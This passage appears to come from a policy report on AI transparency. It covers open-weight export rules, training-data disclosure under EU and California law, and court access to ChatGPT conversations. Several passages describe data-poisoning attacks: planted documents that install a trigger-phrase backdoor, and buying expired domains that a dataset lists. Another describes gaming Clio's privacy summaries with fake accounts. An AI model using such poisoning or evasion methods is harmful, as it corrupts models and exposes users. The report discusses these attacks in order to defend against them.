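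The US federal government has mostly left open models unrestricted. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed weights but not open ones, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, and the 2026 testing framework reportedly excludes them. CAISI does the monitoring that NTIA recommended when it tests Chinese models, but officials have not published a threshold for acting.

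China may end up with the stricter rule. On October 16, 2026, it proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

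Under that wording, a developer could leave its old weights online but might need a licence to publish new ones that contain restricted technology. Hosted access would not need a licence, so the rule could push Chinese developers away from open releases even where the risk of misuse is small. The draft is not final, but developers have had to register some transfers in advance since October 16, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

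### Whether each release makes the next one easier

The usual argument for releasing a capable model is that its marginal risk is small, meaning that the release adds little danger beyond what people could already do. If an attacker can download an equally good model today, withholding a second one protects almost nobody and deprives researchers and private users of the benefits. OpenAI relied partly on this argument to justify releasing gpt-oss.

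The objection is that each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Suppose developers agreed to release any model that scored no more than 10 percentage points above the best open one on ExploitBench. Kimi K3, which scored 8 points more than GLM-5.2, would have qualified. Starting from GLM-5.2's 24%, five releases at the limit would raise the best open score to 74%, though no single decision would have looked important. Wallace and colleagues warned of this themselves and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk.

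DeepSeek's policy only partly avoids the problem. Its red lines are absolute, but L1 models, which include everything weaker than the strongest open model, don't need the red-line analysis. One reckless release by a competitor would therefore exempt many other models from that analysis. The EU's Code of Practice similarly exempts a model from its protections against theft if a more capable model's weights are already public.

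Test scores can also understate marginal risk. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far, but an attacker could run it 38 times for the price of one GLM-5.2 attempt, which may make up for its weaker performance. A new open model that is cheaper to run could therefore increase the danger even if it doesn't outscore existing models.

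The strongest reply is that closed models usually reach a dangerous ability first, which gives defenders time to prepare. AISI measured this lead at 4 to 7 months for the open models it tested in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the scores that the leading closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. This lead helps only defenders who have access to the closed models and enough staff to fix the flaws they find. It helps less against biological weapons, because vaccines are harder to distribute than software updates.

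In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says AI's cyber risks began to materialise in October, with a flood of serious vulnerability disclosures. He sees the strain on emergency cyber teams as a sign that the system is working. The disclosures alone don't show how much open models contributed, since closed models find flaws too.

A model that is no stronger, cheaper or easier to misuse than existing open ones adds little marginal risk, which is a good reason to release it. The developer of a model that would take the lead in a dangerous area should also have to pass a threshold that does not change when a competitor releases a model. If it fails, hosted access preserves many of the benefits while defenders catch up, and the developer can still publish the weights later. In the meantime, it should let outside researchers study the weights under supervision, because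 a company that offers only hosted access also decides who may examine the model. The developer could also release a less dangerous version. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have both announced that they will reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. They would need to fine-tune those models adversarially to find out whether the reduction lasts.

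## Describing training data

A model's weights do not reveal where its training data came from, so outsiders depend on the developer to tell them. Since August 2025, the EU has required developers to publish a summary of the training data for each new general-purpose model, and California has had a similar rule since January 2026. Neither law makes developers publish the data itself, and the disputes are about how detailed the summary must be.

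### Who wants to know, and who might object

Copyright holders want to know whether a developer copied their work, so that they can ask for payment or sue. Models sometimes memorise text they were trained on, which worries people whose data a developer may have used. The parent in the invented case, for example, might ask whether the company trained a model on the conversation about the swallowed poison.

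Safety researchers often want to know what a developer left out of its training data. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from a policy group that supports the California law, argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against a model that helps people build weapons of mass destruction, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed it unless the developer discloses it. Researchers also look for material that should have been left out. Several developers had used LAION-5B, a list of links to images. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory could check it only because it was public, and in December 2023 he found more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse through it.

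Developers object to describing their training data mainly on grounds of trade secrecy. A competitor that knew which sources a developer had chosen, and in what proportions, could skip much of the work of choosing its own. Protecting the privacy of people in the data is a good reason not to publish it, but a weak reason to withhold a summary, because summaries rarely name anyone.

The third objection is that a list of sources could guide someone who wants to poison a model by planting text or images that make it misbehave. The attack is realistic. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a large image collection for $60 by buying expired web addresses that the collection listed. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of several sizes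 produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase.

However, attackers already know that most developers use Wikipedia and large public web archives, so naming these in a summary gives attackers little new information. A long list of smaller sites would help them more, especially if the developer plans to collect from those sites again. The developer can reduce that risk by checking the sites for expired domain names and sudden changes of ownership before publishing the list and before each new collection.

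### The EU template, field by field

Developers must write their public summary of training content using a form that the European Commission published in July 2025. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise their rights under EU law. It covers every stage of training.

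| Part of the form | What the developer must name or state | What it may describe generally or leave out |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Developer, model, any model it modified, date of the newest data | Size, in one of three ranges for each medium; types of content; languages |
| Public datasets | Each "large" dataset, with a link where there is one | All smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and in which media | Everything else, including the licensors' names |
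| Other private datasets | The main ones that are already publicly known | The rest |
| Data scraped from the web | Its crawlers (programs that collect web pages), the dates, and the top 10% of web domains by amount of content | Remaining domains; individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its models, or on data from its other products | Which products, in general terms |
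| Synthetic data | Any general-purpose models on the market that generated it | Other models that generated it |
| Other sources | Whether there are any | A narrative description |
| Processing | Whether it signed the Code of Practice's copyright commitments | How it respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content |

When the Commission designed the form, it weighed transparency against trade secrecy once and set a different level of detail for each type of source. It asks for little about licensed data because the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know what they licensed. It asks for more about public datasets because their contents aren't secret. Developers never have to disclose the exact mix of sources, which is probably what competitors would most like to see. This approach is more predictable than California's redaction clause for safety frameworks, under which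 each developer decides what it must withhold.

The thresholds still leave large gaps. A public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data the developer used in that medium, so no developer has to name more than 33 of them per medium. Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used, contains about 100 gigabytes of text. If a developer used 5,000 gigabytes of public text, Books3 would make up 2% of it, and the developer could cover it with a general description of its smaller datasets.

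The size ranges are also very broad. The middle one for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000.

The list of domains is the most useful part for anyone with a website. A developer that collected pages from 2 million domains would have to list the 200,000 that supplied the most content. The novelist's own site, with a dozen pages, would probably not be among them. If she published on a large blogging platform, the list would show only the platform's name. A small company that collected the same pages would have to list only 1,000 domains, because it may choose the lower of 5% of its domains and 1,000.

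The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a domain that isn't on the list. The list covers only pages that the developer collected itself or had collected for it. If the developer used a ready-made archive such as Common Crawl, it names the archive, and the novelist has to search the archive's public index. Even if she finds her site there, she won't know whether the developer filtered it out before training.

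The AI Office can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a missing or inadequate summary. It will not check whether a developer used a particular work. Its power to enforce the requirement began in August 2026, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries.

### California's twelve topics

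California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), or AB 2013, requires developers to provide a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop any generative AI system they have released or substantially modified since January 2022, if Californians can use it. It applies to companies of any size. The law exempts systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

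Developers must address twelve topics. Most of the answers can be short:

- **Origin**: the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.
- **Content**: the types of data, the number of data points (a general range will do), and how the data serves the system's purpose.
- **Rights and privacy**: whether the datasets include intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information.
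- **Handling**: whether and why the developer cleaned or modified the data, and whether it used synthetic data.
- **Dates**: when the developer collected the data and first used it.

Because of the "or" in "sources or owners", a developer might satisfy the requirement with "public websites" and never name an owner. The parent learns almost nothing from a yes to the question about personal information, since nearly any large collection of web text contains some.

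Unlike the EU, California requires developers to disclose the purpose of their data cleaning, which should cover any removal of text about biological weapons. In its form, the EU asks only about removing illegal content, and virology papers are legal. Researchers may therefore learn more from the Californian summary about whether a developer removed dangerous knowledge, if the developer answers the question properly.

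AB 2013 has no redaction clause and no exception for trade secrets. A developer can still limit transparency by vaguely describing facts it can't lawfully withhold. The act doesn't set its own penalties. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a legislative committee expected the state to enforce the act through California's general law on unfair competition.

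### xAI's challenge

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline. It made three constitutional arguments:

- The law takes its property without compensation, by destroying trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".
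- The law compels speech, in breach of the First Amendment.
- The law is too vague, because it does not define terms such as "dataset" and its list of topics is open-ended.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own too generally and abstractly to support the claim, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). A company making this claim has to identify the secret precisely enough to distinguish it from common knowledge in the field, which it can do in a sealed filing.

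*California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes the ruling at length. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products. California must therefore show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, since evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use. On vagueness, he noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint.

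xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. By November 28 the court had not published a decision. The district court has paused its own proceedings, and developers must still publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the constitutional questions will probably stay open whichever side wins.

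xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could help competitors decide what data to collect. But its own published summary mentions only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, and it is hard to see what a competitor could learn from that. California defends the law as modest because it asks only for high-level descriptions, but the more general those descriptions are, the harder it is to show that they help anyone.

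Mondaq points out that OpenAI and Anthropic complied without apparent difficulty, so xAI needs to explain why its situation is different. This is a fair objection to xAI's claim as it stands, but those companies disclosed very little, so their experience doesn't show that a detailed summary would be harmless. Supporters of the law, including Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology in its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), compare the summary to a list of ingredients. But a summary can be accurate and still too general to be informative, like a food label that lists only "plants, animal products and additives".

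### What the published summaries reveal

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers its systems in a single document. It lists publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives the size of the datasets as "trillions of tokens". Popular AI reports that OpenAI says it began collecting the data around 2018.

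The novelist learns from this that OpenAI collected public material while her books were in print. She can't tell whether it has any of her books or, if it does, whether they came from a licensed publisher or a pirate site. The parent learns that OpenAI uses some information from users, but not whether a particular conversation was included. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that Anthropic's first disclosure, like OpenAI's, stopped well short of describing specific datasets. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston thought the style of Anthropic's document suggested that a chatbot had written it, and took this as a sign that developers were not treating the law seriously. The lack of detail is the stronger complaint, because a chatbot can draft an accurate summary.

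In Europe, the largest developers were slow to publish summaries of their training data. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that they searched in January and found no EU summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft, and scored all five against 242 criteria for transparency and usefulness.

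The best summary came from the Swiss AI Initiative, for its Apertus models, and scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The developers filled in every field, noting any that did not apply. They also released the code that prepares their training data, so a copyright holder with some technical skill can look beyond the summary for a particular text.

Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33% and 25%. When asked whether it had used public data to train the model, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The document had no answers on the source and use of user data, so a data subject would learn nothing about either from it. However, Microsoft did not label the document as the EU summary, and it released Phi-4 early enough to have until August 2027 to publish one.

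Blankvoort and colleagues measured how well developers completed the form, so a summary can score highly and still leave out the fact that a particular reader needs. Bria AI scored 95% for usefulness with a summary for an image model trained only on licensed data. The form requires almost no information about such data, so Bria could complete it well without naming a single licensor. A photographer who suspected that an agency had licensed her pictures without permission would find no lead in the summary.

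OpenAI has since published EU summaries for several models. These summaries are due when a model goes on the market, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, more than three months after the model's system card and four days before the AI Office could begin to impose fines. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on September 2. It also covers all later releases of that model, but OpenAI must update it if a later release uses substantially different training data.

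### Inspecting the data in a lawsuit

A copyright holder who sues can learn far more. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, in a process called discovery. A court can issue a protective order that limits who may see confidential material and forbids them to use it outside the case. The parties usually also agree on a procedure for inspecting training data.

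Authors suing OpenAI in California agreed in September 2024 to terms for inspecting its training data. OpenAI would make the data available at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. The authors' lawyers and experts had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave their phones, cameras and computers outside. They could take notes but could not copy training data into them.

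The expert in that room can search for a title or a distinctive sentence to check whether the work is there. The novelist usually can't go in herself, and her lawyers may not be allowed to tell her everything the expert found. Competitors and attackers learn nothing unless someone violates the order.

The procedure depends on the developer's computers and cooperation. In the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI, the newspapers' experts had spent more than 150 hours searching the training data when OpenAI engineers erased their results from one machine in November 2024. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without its file names and folder structure, so the experts could not use it to trace where the articles had gone. The newspapers' lawyers did not think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change to the machine that the newspapers had requested. An inspection agreement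 should therefore let the experts back up their results under seal.

Lawsuits can also put facts on the public record that no summary contains. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works. Authors could search a list of these works by title to see whether their own were included. The list covered books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries, which is not quite the same as the books it had used for training.

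| Who wants to know | From the EU summary | From the Californian summary | From inspection in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright holder | Large public datasets; whether a site is among the most heavily scraped | Whether the data includes any copyrighted material | Through experts, whether a particular work is in the data |
| Person whose data was used | Whether the developer trains on user conversations | Whether the data includes any personal information | Usually nothing, unless they are suing |
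| Safety researcher | How the developer removes illegal content | Whether and why it cleaned the data | Only what reaches the public record |
| Competitor | Named sources, without the mix | Broad types of source | Nothing it may lawfully use |

### Whether the summaries serve their purpose

Inspection can't replace public summaries, because a court won't order inspection until a copyright holder has some basis for a claim, which a good summary would supply. The EU's summary does this for owners of large websites, who can find their domains listed, and for anyone whose work is in a named dataset with searchable contents. It helps individual authors much less. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors have accused the companies behind Grok of using pirated books. A phrase like "public internet data" doesn't show whether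 the companies did so.

The EU summary serves data subjects reasonably well in one respect. The parent learns from it whether the developer trains on conversations and, if so, can use the GDPR to ask about their own data or object to its use. Such requests don't always work. In California, which has its own privacy law, researchers asked OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and other companies for their own personal data, and none of the replies addressed the request about training data, according to Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

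California's summaries have so far done little for consumers. Someone choosing between two chatbots learns that both developers used public, licensed, user and synthetic data. The state could improve this without a new law by publishing guidance that listing "sources" means naming any public datasets used, as the EU form already requires for large ones. It may prefer to wait for the Ninth Circuit to rule, since a more demanding reading of the law would give xAI a better argument against it.

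A way to ask about a single work would help rightsholders more than longer lists would. A verified rightsholder could submit a domain, a book title or a sample of text, and the developer would tell them whether it was in the training data. Limiting the number of queries would stop a competitor from reconstructing the whole collection, and an attacker would learn only about material they could show was theirs. An attacker who had planted a poisoned page on their own site could still check whether it was in the training data, so the developer might answer only about data it had finished using.

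The main obstacle seems to be that developers want to avoid legal claims. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reported that in December 2025 an OpenAI representative urged California's legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data. Telling one author whether one book was used would reveal almost nothing about how to build a model, but it could give that author grounds to sue.

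## Letting courts, auditors and researchers see user conversations

Training data can show what a developer copied, but someone has to examine user conversations to learn how often its chatbot repeats the material. The *New York Times* and other publishers suing OpenAI asked for millions of these conversations, so a court had to weigh the publishers' need for evidence against the privacy of people who had no part in the lawsuit.

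### The order to keep deleted conversations

When a ChatGPT user deletes a conversation, OpenAI normally erases it from its systems within 30 days. The publishers feared that this would destroy evidence of people using ChatGPT to read paid articles. At a hearing in January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang suggested that users who heard about the case might delete conversations to hide what they had done, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats*. She refused at that point to order OpenAI to keep the conversations, but asked why it couldn't separate and anonymise the ones that users wanted deleted.

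On May 13 she changed course and required OpenAI from then on to store separately all conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered free and paid personal accounts, team accounts and most businesses using its API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or businesses whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing any of their data.

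OpenAI objected that the order made it break its promises to users, and that the publishers were only speculating that they would find something useful. The company kept the conversations in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

Wang wanted to know whether deleted conversations contained a disproportionate amount of evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). The court could have found this out from a random sample. The order instead required OpenAI to keep every deleted conversation, including those about an illness or a divorce from people who had never asked ChatGPT for a news article.

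In October, the two sides agreed to end the order, and OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to preserve the data it had already kept under the order, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to preserve future outputs from certain accounts the two sides had agreed on. A conversation deleted in Ohio in June 2025 might therefore still be in OpenAI's storage, unlike one deleted in France.

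### The order to hand over 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to search conversations that users had not deleted. They asked for a sample of 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, which it would de-identify first, and the publishers accepted this as a start. In October 2025 OpenAI instead offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. The publishers asked the court for all 20 million conversations.

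In a letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) gave several reasons for refusing:

- Its de-identification tool was not designed to remove information that is private but doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details or confidential source code.
- Almost all of the sample was irrelevant. The publishers' own expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations contained relevant material, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.
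- The protective order, which limits who may see confidential evidence, was no reason to hand over irrelevant private material. No court would make Google produce millions of irrelevant Gmail messages on those terms.

OpenAI added that the *Times* had resisted handing over 82,150 of its own ChatGPT logs by citing the same kinds of private information.

The publishers replied that de-identification and the protective order were enough to protect users. They also argued that far more of the sample was relevant, citing research that classified 14% to 24% of ChatGPT conversations as seeking information. OpenAI's answer was persuasive, since a person asking how to poach an egg is seeking information but not news. The publishers had a better argument about control over the searches, because if one side runs them, the other may be unable to check whether they were complete (National Law Review,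 *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026).

Wang's *Order* of November 7 gave the publishers the whole sample. She found that OpenAI had failed to explain why its "exhaustive" de-identification and the protective order did not adequately protect users. She refused OpenAI's request to reconsider, explaining that even conversations without the publishers' content could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. She accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but relied on three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of stored conversations to 20 million, the de-identification, and the protective order.

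District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. He held that OpenAI had cited no legal authority requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of producing evidence. OpenAI had relied on a case about secret and possibly illegal wiretaps, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than the people recorded in that case, because they had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep them.

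Wang was right that irrelevant conversations can matter as evidence, because calculating how rare copying is requires knowing how many conversations contained none. But the publishers' lawyers didn't need to be able to read all those conversations to get a count. A neutral expert could have run both sides' searches over the full sample, reported the totals and handed over the matches, along with a small random batch of the rest as a check. Stein's point about voluntary disclosure also doesn't apply to people whom users wrote about, such as a husband whose wife described his depression to ChatGPT, because they disclosed nothing to OpenAI themselves.

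### What happened to the sample

OpenAI delivered the 20 million conversations on December 15, 2025, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing in January, Wang said this came to over a thousand redactions per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. In a motion for sanctions, the publishers complain that even this version hid some of their own names and web domains, which made it harder to search for their articles (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

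In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. They dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop its models from reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reported that the parties would discuss the safeguards for users in a confidential settlement conference. Users therefore could not find out what those safeguards were before OpenAI handed over the conversations.

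The July motion for sanctions makes more serious allegations. According to the publishers, OpenAI told the court for two years that it had no practical way to search its training data or stored conversations for their articles. Its witness then testified in April 2026 that it had the tools to search conversations and had compiled a de-identified set of 78 million by June 2023. OpenAI responded in May that the publishers had been able to inspect this set since April 2025. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, and to treat it as established that ChatGPT reproduced their work substantially and systematically. Wang asked both sides to propose a schedule for their arguments, according to *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December.

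These are one side's claims, and much of the supporting testimony is redacted. If they are true, they weaken OpenAI's privacy argument, because a company that has already de-identified and searched tens of millions of conversations for its own purposes can't easily tell a court that doing so is too difficult or intrusive.

OpenAI has meanwhile used the sample as evidence in its own favour. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises an October brief in which OpenAI reported that its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. OpenAI had replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers believe the resulting sample under-represents conversations in which ChatGPT fetched articles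 from the web. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported on November 2 that the court had not yet decided whether it could settle the issue without a trial.

### How to grant access

The publishers waited six months between first formally requesting a sample and receiving one they could search. Auditors and researchers who want user conversations can avoid some of that delay by agreeing on a procedure with the company first. Statistical agencies already use similar procedures to let researchers study tax and census records.

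1. **State the question.** "How often does the poison filter let through a dangerous answer?" can be answered with a count. "Why does it fail?" requires somebody to read examples. A request for "all logs about safety" gives nobody a basis for deciding what to leave out.
2. **Take the smallest sample that can answer it.** Fix the selection method in advance, and preserve the selected conversations immediately so that routine deletion does not change the sample.
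3. **De-identify.** Test the tool on a few hundred conversations before running it on millions, and have both sides check that it removes what identifies people without removing the evidence. An hour spent on such a test might have revealed that OpenAI's tool was deleting the publishers' names.
4. **Restrict the setting.** Let named people work on a computer that has no internet connection and doesn't allow copying, as in the room where authors' experts inspected OpenAI's training data.
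5. **Log every query.** If a researcher who is supposed to be studying filter failures searches for a celebrity's name, the log will show it. The company should not be able to read an auditor's queries while the audit is under way, because they reveal what the auditor suspects. An independent custodian can hold the log.
6. **Check outputs before they leave.** A reviewer should remove quotations that could identify someone and combine categories that contain only a handful of people. The reviewer should not remove findings because they embarrass the company.

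The second step depends heavily on how rare the event is. To estimate a failure rate of around 5% to within one percentage point, an auditor needs only about 2,000 conversations. The publishers were looking for something much rarer. If relevant material appears in 0.001% of conversations, the low end of their expert's estimate, ordinary sampling error gives these results:

| Sample | Relevant conversations expected | 95% margin of error | Margin as a share of the estimate |
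|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | ±6 | 62% |
| 5 million | 50 | ±14 | 28% |
| 20 million | 200 | ±28 | 14% |
| 120 million | 1,200 | ±68 | 6% |

A sample of 20 million was therefore not unreasonably large for the question. Expanding it to 120 million would have exposed many more people's conversations. It would have reduced the margin of error from 14% to 6%, which would hardly change the argument about whether copying is common.

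### Why removing names is not enough

A combination of ordinary facts can identify someone who never gives their name. The parent in the invented case might have mentioned the substance, the child's age, the hospital and the day of the accident. A neighbour or a reader of the local newspaper could recognise the family from any two or three of these.

AI has made this kind of matching easy. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that a Claude model had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. Of these, 125 were with scientists. The following month Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, reported using widely available language models with web search to link 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published work. Each link narrowed the possible interviewees to the people who wrote the work, and in some cases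 identified which of them Anthropic had interviewed.

Scientists are easier to identify than most people because they publish their work under their own names, so a quarter is probably too high an estimate for ordinary users. But the interviewees knew that Anthropic might publish what they said, and ordinary chatbot users are less careful. Even if someone could identify only one user in 10,000, a leak of 20 million conversations, each from a different person, would expose 2,000 people.

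Removing more detail makes it harder to match a conversation to a person, but it also destroys evidence. A toxicologist reviewing the parent's conversation needs to know the substance and the child's age to judge whether the chatbot gave good advice, and those facts also help identify the family. De-identification can limit the harm from a leak or a curious reader, but it can't replace limits on who reads the conversations and where.

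### Clio and automated summaries

Many questions about user conversations concern patterns, and software can find these without showing anyone the text. Anthropic described a system for doing this, called Clio, in December 2024. It works in stages:

1. A Claude model writes a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. The system groups similar summaries together.
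3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again omitting anything private.
4. The system discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations.
5. A model checks the remaining descriptions for private information before any analyst sees them.

An analyst at the invented company might read that several thousand people had asked about accidental poisoning at home, but would not see the parent's conversation. Anthropic used Clio to study a million conversations. When Anthropic tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. In real use, Clio uncovered a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, which would have been hard to notice by reading conversations one at a time.

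Anthropic's Economic Index has used Clio since February 2025 to report which kinds of work people do with Claude. *How People Use ChatGPT*, published by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues in September 2025, used automated classifiers to sort about a million conversations without any researcher reading the messages. The publishers cited this study to Judge Wang.

Clio has two weaknesses for anyone trying to hold a company to account. First, it discards small groups of conversations to protect individuals, which also hides rare events. The 24 reproductions that OpenAI's expert found would probably be discarded, as would the first few attempts to build a new kind of weapon. Second, outsiders see only what the company's model wrote about conversations the company selected. An auditor could reduce the second problem by choosing the sample and the questions, and by planting artificial conversations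 to see whether the system reports them.

Its privacy protection also depends on a model following instructions, which models don't always do. An attacker might open many accounts and fill them with invented conversations resembling a target's, hoping to make the group of similar conversations large enough that its description reveals something true about the target.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy addresses this weakness by mathematically limiting what a published result can reveal about any one person. The company adds random noise to the result, so it would look almost the same whether or not that person's data was included.

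Formally, take two datasets, D and D′, which are identical except that one of them contains one extra person's data. A randomised procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the level of privacy. If ε is close to zero, e^ε is close to 1 and the two datasets produce nearly the same results, so privacy is strong. A larger ε allows the results to differ more.

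Suppose the invented company wants to publish how many conversations its poison filter flagged last month. The true number is 400, and each conversation came from a different person, so adding or removing one person changes the count by at most 1. The standard method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the distribution is that maximum change divided by ε. About 95% of the time, the noise will move the count up or down by less than three times the scale.

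| Privacy setting | Scale of noise | Published count, 95% of the time | How far a suspicion of 50% could rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 1 | 397 to 403 | 73% |
| ε = 0.1 | 10 | 370 to 430 | 52.5% |

The last column is about someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the parent's conversation was counted. Even if that person already knows about everyone else in the dataset, the published number can raise their estimate to at most 73% at the weaker setting, and barely at all at the stronger one.

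The stronger setting is accurate enough for most public purposes. If the count rose from 400 to 500 the next month, readers could be confident that the increase was real. They couldn't distinguish a rise to 420 from noise, although they easily could at ε = 1. A count of 4 would be nearly useless at the stronger setting.

If one person can have up to five flagged conversations, removing that person could change the count by 5, so the noise must be five times as large. Privacy losses also add up across queries. If an auditor could ask for the same count 100 times at ε = 0.1, with fresh noise each time, the average of the answers would typically be within 2 of the true number, and the total privacy loss would be ε = 10, which guarantees very little. The company therefore needs to cap the total ε and count every query toward the cap, which is another reason to keep a log.

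In 2025 Google researchers combined the two approaches in a system called Urania, which groups and describes conversations much as Clio does but with a differential privacy guarantee. This guarantee makes the descriptions less precise. No such system can show a court the words a chatbot produced, so someone will still have to read some conversations to settle a dispute about whether it copied a particular article.

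### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

Academic researchers usually aren't party to a lawsuit that would let them demand data, and most depend on what companies offer. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives them a stronger claim to data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large.

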